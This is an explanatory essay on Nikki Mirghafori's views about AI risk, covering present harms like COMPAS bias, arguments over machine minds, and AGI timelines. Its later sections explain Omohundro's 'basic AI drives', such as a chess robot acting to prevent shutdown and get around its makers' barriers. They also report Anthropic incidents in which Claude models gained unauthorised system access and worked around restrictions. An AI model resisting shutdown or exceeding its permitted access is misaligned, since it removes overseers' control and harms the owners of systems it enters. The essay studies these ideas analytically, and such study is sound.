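# Nikki Mirghafori on AI risk, fear and equanimity

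## Who Nikki Mirghafori is and what she has said about AI

Nikki Mirghafori, a computer scientist and Buddhist teacher in California, thinks the artificial intelligence (AI) already in use deserves serious concern because people build it, choose its data and decide its purpose. She thinks fear of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical machine that could set its own tasks and learn in any field, is largely misplaced. She considers fear useful when it moves people to act ethically, but wasted when it leaves them frozen.

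In Return on Intelligence's *Unpacking the Ethics and Quelling Fears of AI with Nikki Mirgahfori* (2024), a podcast episode hosted by Rich Fernandez, Mirghafori acknowledged that AGI calls for some concern in the long term and said people should keep an eye out for it. She objects that people worry so much about AGI, which does not exist, that they have too little concern left for existing machines.

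### Her career

Mirghafori earned her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1998 with research on speech recognition. After a few years at Silicon Valley startups, she returned to Berkeley, where she led research collaborations, supervised doctoral students and taught.

dblp's *Nikki Mirghafori*, her entry in an independent index of computer science publications, lists 31 items from 1994 to 2016. The early papers include several on why speech recognisers stumble over people who talk fast. Later ones concern speaker recognition, which identifies who is talking, and speaker diarization, which works out who spoke when in a recording. One paper from 2007 uses neural networks to detect laughter. Her biographies, such as the one from the Omega Institute, a retreat centre, give a higher figure of more than 40 papers and add several patents. The index does not cover everything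 a researcher publishes, which may explain the gap. On either count she had a substantial research career in one part of AI.

Her last technical paper in the index dates from 2013, and the only entry for 2016 is a mindfulness event at a speech technology conference. When Fernandez introduced her in May 2024 as an instructor at Berkeley, she corrected him, saying that she no longer taught there and that, although she had worked on the ethics of AI for some years, it was "not hands on research at this point".

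Mirghafori told Return on Intelligence that her research included training language models, programs that estimate which words are likely to follow which, when they were much weaker than today's. She credits most of the progress since then to faster processors, cheaper memory and more data, with relatively few changes to the algorithms. But the deep neural networks behind current systems began to succeed in about 2012, and her technical publications stop a year later, nearly a decade before ChatGPT. She can explain from long practice how a program learns patterns from data and how a bad choice of data spoils the result. When she estimates how far such programs will go, she does so as a well-informed observer, since a career in speaker recognition gives her no special insight into that question.

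Mirghafori is a Buddhist teacher in the Theravada tradition, the oldest surviving school of Buddhism. According to a profile in Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, she studied with the Burmese meditation master Pa Auk Sayadaw, who authorised her to teach in 2008. She received a second authorisation in 2016, after a four-year teacher training that three American meditation centres ran together. She now teaches at two of those centres, Spirit Rock in Woodacre and the Insight Meditation Center in Redwood City, and sits on Spirit Rock's board, according to AudioDharma's *Nikki Mirghafori*, a biography on a site of recorded Buddhist talks.

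She also advises AI and Faith, a community in which technologists and religious leaders discuss the ethics of AI. According to the notes for Mo Gawdat's podcast, Slo Mo, she served on a committee of the IEEE, a large professional body for engineers, that worked on a standard for measuring how AI affects human well-being.

Each of her claims about AI may draw on her work as a scientist, her work as a Buddhist teacher, or both, and she has sometimes said which. In 2017, when she doubted that a machine could ever be conscious, she said she was speaking less as a scientist than as someone who had spent long periods in silent meditation. Two years later she took a similar position "as an AI scientist and a Buddhist teacher".

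### The record, 2017 to 2025

She has made few public statements on AI, and several exist in writing only as other people's summaries or advertisements, so what can safely be attributed to her depends on the item.

The earliest is a dialogue with Steve Omohundro, an AI scientist who works on steering the technology toward good ends. They recorded it on 2 November 2017 at the California Institute of Integral Studies, and Tricycle printed it at length. Omohundro gives most of the explanations of AI and nearly all of the forecasts. Mirghafori introduces karma, which she explains as action whose moral character depends on intention. For example, a thief and a surgeon may both slit open a stomach, with different karmic results. She calls the technology "agnostic" and says that good or evil lies in how people use it. She mentions the widespread fear of robots taking over but does not yet argue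 against it.

Mirghafori makes that argument in *How AI Really Threatens Us*, an essay published in the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar on 1 August 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. The essay is available in full and is the only place where she sets out her whole position in her own written prose, from the definitions through her doubts about AGI to the proper use of fear. It is therefore the best source for her exact wording.

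Tricycle scheduled an hour-long online conversation between Mirghafori and its editor-in-chief, James Shaheen, for 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The announcement lists the questions, including whether AI can become conscious and how it is already affecting human agency, but not her answers.

Mirghafori discussed AI on two podcasts in 2024, by which time large numbers of people had used a chatbot. She recorded one of them, Deep Transformation's *Bringing Ethics and Wisdom to AI*, on 29 January. The only written record of it is a set of show notes with a list of time stamps, which is decent evidence of her views but poor evidence of her exact words. The notes include the strong claim that "fear mongering" about AGI does everyone a disservice, for instance, but that wording is the note writer's. The only remark about AI they quote directly from her is about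 how much good the technology can do.

The other podcast is the conversation with Fernandez, published on 14 May 2024. Its full transcript is the longest record of her views on AGI, but it is machine-generated and garbles the most important terms. "Narrow AI" appears as "an AI" or "and I", "AGI" appears once as "HCI", and "Theravada in Buddhism", or something close to it, appears as "terrified in Buddhism". The meaning is usually clear from context. For example, when she compares the two worries, she is more concerned about "and AI" in the transcript, but she immediately explains that she means what is here now, which can only be narrow AI. Where the context doesn't settle the meaning, paraphrasing is safer than quoting.

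Three items follow in 2025. The first is AI and Faith's *AI and Grief*, a podcast about chatbots that imitate the dead and more speculative ideas such as uploading a mind to a computer. Its page is undated, but an episode list for AI and Faith gives 29 May 2025, which fits the organisation's theme for May and June that year. Only the show notes are in writing. The next is Mirghafori's second essay for Lion's Roar, *How to Practice Mindfulness in the Digital Age* (2025), published on 31 July and again available in full. It discusses attention, kindness and habit in the use of screens, with a short paragraph on ChatGPT and none on AGI.

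The latest item is a webinar that Tricycle scheduled for 15 October 2025. The announcement, *Interdependent Intelligence* (2025), says the discussion will cover how Buddhist wisdom might inform the building and use of AI, what people should hand over to it, and what agency means if everything depends on everything else. None of the listed questions is about AGI, though she may well have spoken about it on the day.

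Mirghafori has made no known statement on AI in 2026, and her last known comments on AGI are from May 2024. Later events can show whether her arguments from 2019 and 2024 were good, but neither those events nor her silence can show whether she still makes them.

### What she means by narrow AI and AGI

Much of her case depends on how she divides AI in two, and she has drawn the division in two different ways.

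The later version is simpler. She told Return on Intelligence that AI in general is any system that does something people associate with human intelligence, such as recognising speech, interpreting images or making plans. Narrow AI, which she also calls weak AI, is AI for which a person defines the input, the output and what counts as a correct result. One of her examples is a contest in which Netflix offered a million dollars for the best recommendation system. People supplied the records of what viewers had liked, asked for predictions of what those viewers would like next, and decided what "best" meant. The program found the pattern. She puts every existing system in this class, including Siri, Google Translate, autonomous vehicles and ChatGPT.

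In her account, AGI would not need people to do this. It could define a new task for itself, move into a new domain and change how it learns. Her example is a computer vision system that gathers and cleans a different kind of data on its own, then trains itself to recognise speech. She calls the possibility of such a machine a hypothesis. She considers it a further hypothesis that the machine might also become conscious and have feelings, and she sets that aside to discuss the simpler one.

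During the interview, Fernandez suggested that AGI was the kind of AI that mattered for training and education at work. Mirghafori disagreed, saying that a narrow system is enough for that as long as somebody sets the domain.

Her 2019 definition rests on something else. There, weak AI simulates the mental states and behaviour of beings like us without having any such states, much as a hurricane modelled on a computer blows nothing down. Strong AI is the idea that a machine could really have a mind. Mirghafori does separate two versions of that idea, the claim that machines can think and the claim that they can be conscious, but she keeps both under the one heading and rejects them more or less together. By 2024 they have come apart, and the first can be discussed without the second. (The show notes from January of that year still describe AGI as self-aware and conscious, so either the change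 came late or the writer of the notes ran the two together.)

The difference between the two definitions is easy to miss because she classifies existing systems the same way in both years. But suppose a future program chose its own problems, taught itself whatever it needed and outdid the experts in every field, with nothing going on inside that anyone would call a mind. It would be weak AI under her 2019 definition and AGI under her 2024 one. Evidence about what machines can do therefore bears directly on her later claim but hardly affects the earlier one, which is a thesis in the philosophy of mind.

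ChatGPT is a difficult case for the 2024 definition. The same program drafts contracts, writes advertisements and corrects code, so it does not seem narrow in the ordinary sense. Mirghafori answers that the companies adopting it decide what its domain is and how it should behave there, while the program only produces new patterns of a kind it has already seen. This fairly describes how businesses were using chatbots in early 2024, but it makes narrowness depend on who defines the task rather than on the program's range of abilities. If a user's instruction counts as a human defining the task, a system could become extremely capable in every field and remain narrow as long as it followed instructions. Many people who worry about AGI have breadth and skill in mind, so they and Mirghafori can expect similar machines and still disagree about whether AGI is near.

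From 2017 onward, she consistently traces what AI systems do back to people. In the dialogue with Omohundro, she surmised that the karmic results of an AI program's actions rest with its creators, since an automatic system has no intention of its own in the human sense. In 2019 she granted that machine learning lets a program infer its own rules, but added that humans design the learning algorithm and choose the data, so a bias in either will reappear in the program's decisions. In her 2024 account, people define the task. So when she calls a system narrow, she also implies that somebody can be held to account for what it does.

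## The harms from present AI that she wants people to act on

Mirghafori's case for worrying about existing AI doesn't depend on predictions about future AI. People gather the data a program learns from, set its target and decide what it is used for. A fault in any of these affects every decision the program makes, possibly millions of them, even if the program doesn't want anything. In 2019, Mirghafori wrote that the challenge of ethical AI is as crucial as climate change. In the dialogue that Tricycle printed in 2017, she had said that AI magnifies people's impact "by orders of magnitude", so that a rich person might command a great many AI soldiers, or a society might have a great many AI nurses.

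Mirghafori bases her view on the Buddhist rule that karma follows from intention, which she applied in the dialogue to how people treat machines. Unplugging a robot to rob a bank is different from unplugging it to stop it from doing harm. She uses the same rule to support her claims that the technology is neutral and that its makers bear the karmic results.

This account fits deliberate misuse well but is a poorer fit for accidents, which make up much of her list. An engineer who trains a face detector mostly on pictures of pale faces probably means no harm. Buddhist ethics can still account for this case, because it counts delusion, along with greed and hatred, among the roots of unwholesome action. But then the fault lies in what the engineer overlooked, and good intentions won't correct it.

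### The harms she names

Most of the accidents come from data. Mirghafori told Return on Intelligence about an image recognition system that could not find dark-skinned faces because its training pictures included too few of them (she couldn't remember which company had made it). She said programs that screen résumés reproduce the habits of human recruiters and pass over women and people with ethnic names. She also worries about what companies do with the personal data they hold, including whether they sell it, and about "black box" systems whose decisions nobody can explain.

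Her examples of misuse are voice cloning, faked videos that swing an election, and weapons that have power over life and death without human oversight. In 2024 she called the length of recording needed to imitate a voice "scary short". In May 2025, the FBI warned that impostors were sending AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior US officials. By then, faked videos had also reached her own religious community. *Buddhist orgs are issuing warnings about AI deepfake videos* (Sperry, 2024) reports that the communities of two well-known teachers, Jetsunma Tenzin Palmo and Yongey Mingyur Rinpoche, warned about fakes within the same week.

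She has also mentioned harms to society at large, mostly in passing. In 2017 she asked whether AI would leave a few "haves" and a huge population of "have-nots". She was calmer about jobs. When Fernandez suggested in 2024 that ChatGPT might replace journalists, she answered that the people she saw were using it to get more done. She said it could help with a draft but lacked the creativity to produce the final version, though she allowed that this might change. In her 2025 essay, she is more critical of products that compete for attention, which she says serve advertisers and treat the user as the thing for sale.

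The example of rude children comes from Omohundro, who told Mirghafori that parents were complaining about Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Because Alexa never gets angry or requires a "please", some children had begun ordering their friends and parents about too. Mirghafori connected this with karma, which she says includes habits of mind. On this view, a child who practises rudeness on a machine becomes more inclined to it everywhere. The idea is plausible, but Omohundro offered only an anecdote, and by 2024 the show notes for Deep Transformation presented the idea as fact. According to the same notes, she predicts that many people will be fooled into attributing a mind to a chatbot.

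Companies make commercial use of that tendency by selling programs that imitate the dead. The notes for AI and Faith include the question of whether such "griefbots" deepen mourning or distort it, but not her answer. Scientific American describes a growing number of start-ups selling them in Asia, Europe and North America, and quotes researchers who imagine patients talking to one and then discussing the experience with a human therapist. Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska of the University of Cambridge is warier, saying in Science News' *Should we use AI to resurrect digital 'ghosts' of the dead?* that they create an illusion that the dead person is still alive. A scholar of Buddhism goes further in The Conversation's *It is becoming easier to create AI avatars of the deceased*, recalling Kisa Gautami, a mother who carried her dead child around town looking for someone to revive the body. The scholar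 argues that an avatar may likewise keep mourners from the changes grief could bring.

### COMPAS in numbers

In 2019, Mirghafori's main example of biased AI was COMPAS, a commercial program that scores American defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. In her one sentence about it, she said it predicts that Black defendants pose a higher risk "than they actually do."

The claim goes back to a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, described in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters took the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending.

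| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| Scored 5 or more, among those not arrested again | 45% | 23% |
| Scored below 5, among those arrested again | 28% | 48% |
| Arrested again, among those who scored 5 or more | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the fourth and fifth rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high score, while white defendants who were arrested again were more likely than Black ones to have a low score. Northpointe, the developer, replied in its *Response to ProPublica* that it "unequivocally rejects" the charge of racial bias. It argued from the last row that a high score meant about the same chance of another arrest whatever the defendant's race. ProPublica accepted that this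 chance was about 60 percent for both groups, but stood by its finding about the errors.

Both sides can be right because they divide the same mistakes by different totals. COMPAS gave high scores to 805 Black defendants and 349 white defendants who were not arrested again. They were 37 percent of the Black defendants with high scores and 41 percent of the white defendants with high scores, which is close to equal. But they were 45 percent of the Black defendants who were not arrested again, compared with 23 percent of the white defendants who were not.

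Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that no adjustment to the program could have satisfied both sides. Write p for the share of a group who are arrested again, PPV for the share of high scorers who are, FPR for the share of people not arrested again who had high scores, and FNR for the share of people arrested again who had low ones. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

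If two groups have the same PPV but different p, they can't have both the same FPR and the same FNR unless the program never wrongly gives anyone a high score. Whoever uses such a program has to decide which kind of equality matters more, and they can't work that out from the data alone.

According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing mistake in ProPublica's dataset raised the two-year rate of new arrests for the whole sample from 36 to 45 percent. The figures in the table's second and last rows are therefore too high, but the mistake hardly affects the error rates that ProPublica emphasised.

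Mirghafori's sentence closely follows ProPublica's own summary, and it is true in one sense. *The impossibility of "fairness"* (2017) points out that the share of Black defendants who got high scores was larger than the share who were arrested again, while for white defendants it was smaller. But her sentence also suggests that a given score overstates the risk when the defendant is Black, which the figures don't support. No one knows what risk defendants "actually" pose, because the records show arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures in which police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19 percent of property crimes. If police catch Black offenders more readily than white ones, the real difference between the groups is smaller than the table suggests. It would have been safer to say that the program's false alarms fell more heavily on Black defendants.

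Researchers are still working on the same data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, used causal methods to separate bias in the dataset from bias that the model adds. They found both, and concluded that regression models such as COMPAS worsen the bias in their data. They also argue that making the predictions fairer need not make them less accurate in the way that matters. Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, compared how soon Black and white defendants in the same risk group were rearrested. They detected no difference at first, but one appeared among low-risk defendants after about nine months. They suggest that unequal access to housing, jobs and social support may explain it. If so, the fairer data that Mirghafori asks for would help with only part of the problem, and the rest would need other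 kinds of policy.

### Her remedies

Mirghafori starts from the engineering point that every learning program optimises something. She asks whether its makers have chosen to optimise revenue or some wider good, and which groups they have left out. She then calls for representative data, decisions that someone can explain, and companies that are accountable for the results.

COMPAS shows why companies may not volunteer an explanation. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) discusses State v. Loomis, a 2016 case in which a Wisconsin defendant objected that he could not examine a formula the company kept secret. The court let judges keep using the scores as long as the report they received warned of the secrecy and of doubts about how the program treats minorities.

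Fernandez raised the commercial problem with her, saying that investors reward growth "almost by any means necessary". Mirghafori agreed that the system pushes that way but said people still have a choice. If the conflict were insoluble, they could only do nothing, and she pointed to entrepreneurs who do good work while going "a little against the stream". She added that chasing ever more money is unsatisfying and ends in burnout. This is a fair answer to a founder who feels helpless, but it is weaker against the objection itself, because a few conscientious companies do not restrain the others. An executive who is happy with growth at any price has no reason to listen to her, but would still be subject to public rules.

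The rules she has praised have had mixed success. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own agencies from using facial recognition (Mehrotra, 2019, *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*). Biometric Update's *San Francisco passes ban on police and city use* noted that the ban exempted the airport, the port and private businesses, and let police use footage from private cameras. In March 2024 voters passed Proposition E, which loosened the controls on police surveillance. 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) judged that later changes had made the ban ineffective by July 2026. That month, the city's legislators were due to consider a bill that would reduce oversight further, according to Bultman (2026) in *Provision in Megabill Could Lead to More Surveillance in SF*. The title of Sturm (2026),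 *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It*, summarises the change.

The IEEE has made more progress toward its own modest aims. In 2019 Mirghafori counted more than a dozen of its groups working on ethical design. It published a standard on AI and human well-being in 2020 and one on handling ethical concerns during design in 2021, among others, but companies don't have to adopt them. In 2024 she recommended that listeners read the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House released in October 2022. It covers discrimination, data privacy and explanation, much as she does, but it never had legal force. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, and the blueprint is now an archived document.

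### Whether the technology is neutral

In 2017, Omohundro gave Mirghafori a reason for doubt. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, played moves that no human had ever played. Its programmers set its general direction but did not choose those moves. He thought a robot might one day kill someone in the same unplanned way, and that people would then have to blame the robot. He also described an art project in which a program spent bitcoin on random purchases from the dark web, a hidden part of the internet, including ecstasy pills. The police "arrested" the program when the exhibition closed.

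Neither example weakens her view much. AlphaGo's strange moves served the purpose its makers had given it, and artists who told a program to shop at random in an illegal market should have expected that it might buy drugs.

Some harms are harder to trace to anyone's intentions. In a case she discussed in 2024, Microsoft's Bing chatbot urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife, which neither the company nor the journalist had wanted. A child who means no disrespect can still learn it from Alexa, which responds to commands and doesn't ask for courtesy. And if Cofone and Khern-am-nuai are right, an ordinary statistical model can add to the racial bias in its data without anyone deciding that it should.

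So it is reasonable to call AI neutral as a general technique, since it can serve a nurse or a soldier. The claim is much less convincing for a finished product, which has a target and a way of treating its users built in. Mirghafori's complaint about products designed to capture attention implies as much. Her belief that the makers are responsible still holds, but it can't rest on their intentions alone. Microsoft is responsible for what Bing told the journalist because it released a system whose behavior it could not predict, whatever it had hoped the system would do. That kind of responsibility matters even more with AI agents that act against their instructions.

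## Why she tells people not to fear superintelligent machines, and how that has held up

AI agents that act against their instructions also bear on Mirghafori's advice not to fear superintelligent machines. She first gave her reasons in the 2019 essay, before companies were selling such agents. She argued that fear of machine overlords comes mainly from belief in strong AI, meaning a machine with an actual mind, which she considered a long way off and probably impossible. Anyone who accepts this, she argued, can let the fear go and turn their energy to the biased and easily misused systems that already exist. She blamed much of the fear on films such as *2001*, with its computer HAL, and *The Matrix*, in which machines use humans as batteries.

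### Her reasons for doubting that machines can have minds

In the essay she relies on the Berkeley philosopher John Searle, who wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". The words come from his 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI (Hibbard, 2014, *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). In the preceding sentence, Searle concludes that superintelligent computers rising up and killing people "all by themselves" are not a real danger. According to Levine's summary in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, Searle thinks computers endanger people only when other people misuse them, as they might misuse fire or nuclear reactions. Mirghafori holds much the same view.

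Searle's case goes back to his Chinese room argument of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and he uses the book to work out which symbols to copy and pass back. They think he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand any of it. Searle argues that a computer running a program does the same thing as the man, so running a program isn't enough for understanding.

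Mirghafori makes the same point when she compares weak AI to a simulated hurricane. A simulated hurricane doesn't get anyone wet, but simulating some activities is the same as doing them. A program that simulates adding two numbers, for example, produces their sum. Searle and his critics disagree about whether thinking is more like a hurricane or like addition, so the comparison illustrates her view but gives no reason to accept it.

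She had given two other reasons in the 2017 dialogue that Tricycle printed. The first was published reports of surgical patients who had no brain activity but later described what they had seen and heard during the operation, in accounts that the staff confirmed. She thought these reports cast doubt on the idea that consciousness depends on the brain. The second was her own meditation. Long silent practice had opened her mind in ways she had not known were possible, and she did not think a material thing could reach the kinds of states that human beings can.

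These grounds are hard to reconcile with Searle's. He thinks brains produce consciousness through their biology, much as stomachs produce digestion, and that a program lacks what is needed. If patients could see and hear without a working brain, he would be wrong about how consciousness is produced, and it would be harder to say in advance what else might be conscious. Meditation is good evidence of what a trained human mind can experience, but she can't learn from it whether a machine experiences anything.

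*What AI Means for Buddhism* (Nervig, 2024) describes Mirghafori's reaction to LaMDA, a Google chatbot that the engineer Blake Lemoine declared sentient in 2022. Lemoine had asked it about a Zen saying, and it answered that an enlightened person can return to the ordinary state to help others "and then go back into enlightenment". Mirghafori called the program "a very, very smart parrot" and said it was mistaken, because awakening changes a person's whole outlook and nobody moves in and out of it. She is right that fluent talk about enlightenment doesn't show that a program is sentient, since Buddhist books are full of such talk. But the mistake doesn't show that LaMDA isn't sentient, because plenty of conscious beginners would make it too.

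Mirghafori prefers the term "benevolent AI" to "compassionate AI", according to the notes for Walsh and Dupuy's podcast, Deep Transformation. The notes don't include her reason, but the preference would fit her view of machines, since a program could do good without feeling anything, whereas compassion ordinarily involves being moved by someone's suffering. Crockett similarly argues in *What AI Can't Know*, a December 2026 essay in Lion's Roar, that nobody can program compassion, because people learn ethical wisdom through their bodies and from one another.

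By 2024 Mirghafori was making a more cautious case that barely involved consciousness. She told Return on Intelligence that many scientists think AGI is impossible, that it would be "years and years" away if it came at all, and that people don't need it for the useful things they want from AI. She also acknowledged that "opinions differ" and that AGI deserves some long-term concern. She named the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li as an ally in turning people's attention to narrow AI.

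### Whether a machine needs a mind to be dangerous

Searle brings in consciousness because, he argues, a superintelligence could destroy people out of malice only if the malice were real, and real malice requires consciousness. This is a good answer to people who fear a hateful robot, but Bostrom did not have that fear. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, points out in its 2015 reply, *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, that Bostrom's definition of superintelligence leaves open whether the machine has any experience. MIRI also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the danger is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions".

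Steve Omohundro, Mirghafori's partner in the 2017 dialogue, had worked out this alternative ten years earlier. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume the following year, argues that a system with a harmless goal may still behave harmfully. In a short lecture on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, took a chess-playing robot as his example. He counts a system as intelligent if it takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal is and however its makers built it. Such a system in effect rates each possible action *a* by its expected utility:

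EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

Here *o* is a possible outcome, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of that outcome if the system takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is the value the system assigns to it. Suppose U is the number of chess games a robot wins, and the robot predicts 1,000 more wins if it keeps running and none if somebody turns it off. An action with a 1 percent chance of preventing the shutdown then adds ten expected wins. The robot will take that action unless it would also lose more than ten expected wins by doing so, even if it has no fear of death or dislike of the person turning it off.

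Omohundro derives the other "drives" in the same way. The robot tries to get more computing power and energy because they would help with chess, as with almost any goal. If someone changed its goal to checkers, it would win fewer games of chess, so it protects the goal it has. It also looks for ways to improve its own software, and treats any barriers its makers put up to stop this as further problems to solve. He says it would "behave like a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

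In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström uses this line of thought against Searle. Searle admits that a computer might in principle reproduce all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström therefore grants him that a machine has no real desires, and calls whatever produces the same behaviour in it a "z-desire" (z for zombie). A chess program that adjusts itself by playing huge numbers of games against its earlier versions may come to place both its rooks on a particular file, though no programmer told it to. A z-desire is enough to make it put them there. A superintelligent machine with a z-desire to wipe out humanity would be just as dangerous as one with a real desire to do so.

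Machines without minds have already caused large financial losses. MIRI cites Knight Capital, an American firm that lost $440 million in forty-five minutes in 2012 because of faulty trading software. Russell gives a general reason why a more capable system could do worse. If its objective depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the rest to extremes, and people may care a great deal about the rest. When Mirghafori asks engineers what they are optimising for and whom they have left out, she too assumes that a program will pursue its target at the expense of whatever its makers forgot to mention.

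Omohundro faces better objections than Searle's. The psychologist Steven Pinker, also quoted by MIRI, says that "being smart is not the same as wanting something", and that a clever machine need not want power. The reply is that a machine could want power as a means to another goal, since extra computers would be useful even to one that wanted only to calculate more digits of pi. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, disputes the idea of a machine whose goal always justifies the means.

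That picture claims too much if it covers every system. Omohundro supports it with a theorem from economics. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying to travel in a circle, and a system that avoids every loss of this kind must act as if it were maximising some utility function. But the theorem doesn't specify which function. A program whose utility function covers only its answer to the current question gains nothing from staying on afterwards. The strength of the drives therefore depends on what designers and training lead a system to pursue, and for how long. Omohundro allows for this when he defines drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

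Evidence from working systems supports part of his argument. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The models were deliberately run without their cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside evaluator's set-up error had given them internet access. Anthropic blamed its operational security, but also found two faults in the models, one of them a "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, such as working around a restriction to reach data that required a fee, which the company said had minimal real-world impact.

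These cases show a system working around an obstacle, as Omohundro predicted, though none involved a machine resisting shutdown or stockpiling resources for later. Investigators could establish this without deciding whether Claude has experiences. By Mirghafori's definitions, Claude is also weak AI, the kind with which, she said, "the humans are still behind the wheel".

The first step of her argument therefore fails even if she and Searle are right about the second. She has an answer for people who fear a robot that wakes up and hates them, but the fear that Bostrom, Russell and Omohundro describe never depended on strong AI in her 2019 sense. When she and Omohundro spoke in 2017, he was "very convinced" that material objects could be intelligent, in the sense of making choices that lead to desired outcomes, but did not know whether they could be conscious. Mirghafori doubts that machines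 will ever be conscious. That question matters for how people should treat them, but it has little bearing on how safe they are.

### How close AGI is

Her 2024 argument depends more on how far away AGI is. In 2019 she wrote that even the most optimistic proponents thought strong AI was decades away. Five years later she told Return on Intelligence that even people who thought AGI was around the corner meant "ten, 20 years away at least".

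Neither statement describes the optimists correctly. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had long predicted that a machine would pass for human in conversation around 2029, ten years after her essay and five after the interview. Kurzweil was an outlier, but ordinary researchers also took early dates seriously. In a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in AI, reported by MIRI, the median estimates were a 10 percent chance that AI could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person by 2024, and a 50 percent chance by 2050.

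As a guess at the most likely date, however, her figure of ten to twenty years from 2024, or 2034 to 2044, was a little earlier than the date at which the experts in that survey gave even odds.

Other forecasters expect something similar far sooner. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who founded the AI Futures Project, told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in September 2025 that AGI could arrive by 2029. His scenario, *AI 2027*, describes rapid progress to superintelligence, sped up by a race between the United States and China. That progress could end in a takeover by AI whose goals conflict with people's.

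AI systems have changed quickly. In the 2024 interview, Mirghafori described ChatGPT as a help with first drafts. Two years later, Claude models were getting into other people's computers during security tests. That still isn't AGI by her definition, but it goes far beyond helping with drafts.

She also said in that interview that ChatGPT is "not learning". In one sense this was correct, because a conversation with a user does not change the underlying model. *Insights from the Frontier* (Kinas, 2026), a summary of interviews that leading figures in AI gave in January 2026, lists continual learning among the things that systems still lacked. The gap has mattered less than she implied, because companies train a new model every few months, and each can do more than the last whether or not it learns from its users.

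In January 2024, according to the notes for Walsh and Dupuy's podcast, Mirghafori said that AI could not improve itself and perhaps never would. But Bostrom, as MIRI summarises him, expects something more gradual than a system rewriting itself without human help. Once AI can do good scientific work in fields such as computer science, it takes over more and more of the work of improving AI. Because it works faster and more cheaply than human programmers, it could leave them far behind. On that account, the change could be well under way before any system improves itself unaided, so the possibility deserves to be taken seriously before such a system exists.

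Nobody can say which of the forecasts is right, and Mirghafori is entitled to prefer the later ones, but they are less reassuring than she takes them to be. Bostrom thought the experts in the 2013 survey had left too little room for late dates, but he still wanted work on safety to start at once. As MIRI explains, it would be little consolation to learn that AGI was 200 years away if safe AGI was 250 years away, so a later date helps only if people use the time to work on safety. Her advice to keep an eye out for AGI is sound on any of these timelines, but following it takes more attention than something that "may or may not" arrive would seem to need.

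### Whether fear of AGI crowds out other concerns

In the last step of her argument, Mirghafori assumes that people can only worry so much, so worrying about AGI makes them worry less about present harms. Many critics of talk about human extinction have made the same complaint.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested it in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025). They ran three online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose their analysis after seeing the data. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its immediate effects on society or its benefits. The researchers then compared how worried the groups were about different dangers.

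Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more to begin with. Mirghafori described nearly the opposite in 2024, a public too "freaked out" about AGI to care enough about the AI systems it already had.

The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. Hoes and Gilardi did not study legislatures or foundations, which may still have to choose between the two subjects when they have time for only one hearing on AI or a fixed budget. They also did not study people who have strongly feared AGI for months, some of whom may well have little energy left for anything else. Mirghafori teaches meditation and may meet more of these people than a survey would include. For the public at large, though, the best available evidence is against her, and nobody has shown that reassuring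 people about AGI makes them do more about biased software.

They may not have to choose often, because some of the same measures serve both purposes. The accountability Mirghafori wants from a company whose program misjudges job applicants would apply equally to a company whose agents get into other people's computers.

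## How she advises people to meet fear of AI and turn it into action

Mirghafori wants people to turn their fears about AI, whatever they are, into action. Her 2019 essay gives this advice most fully, in four steps that she doesn't number.

Mirghafori's first step is to find out what the feared thing is. She says understanding is one of Buddhism's many ways of working with fear, so her essay begins by defining weak and strong AI. A fear that rests on a mistake should fade once the person sees it. The second step is to keep the kind of fear that stops a person from acting badly. The third is not to freeze in "a feeling of overwhelm or inaction". Finally, she asks readers to use their "voice, votes, and energy" to see that people design AI with kindness, fairness and honesty.

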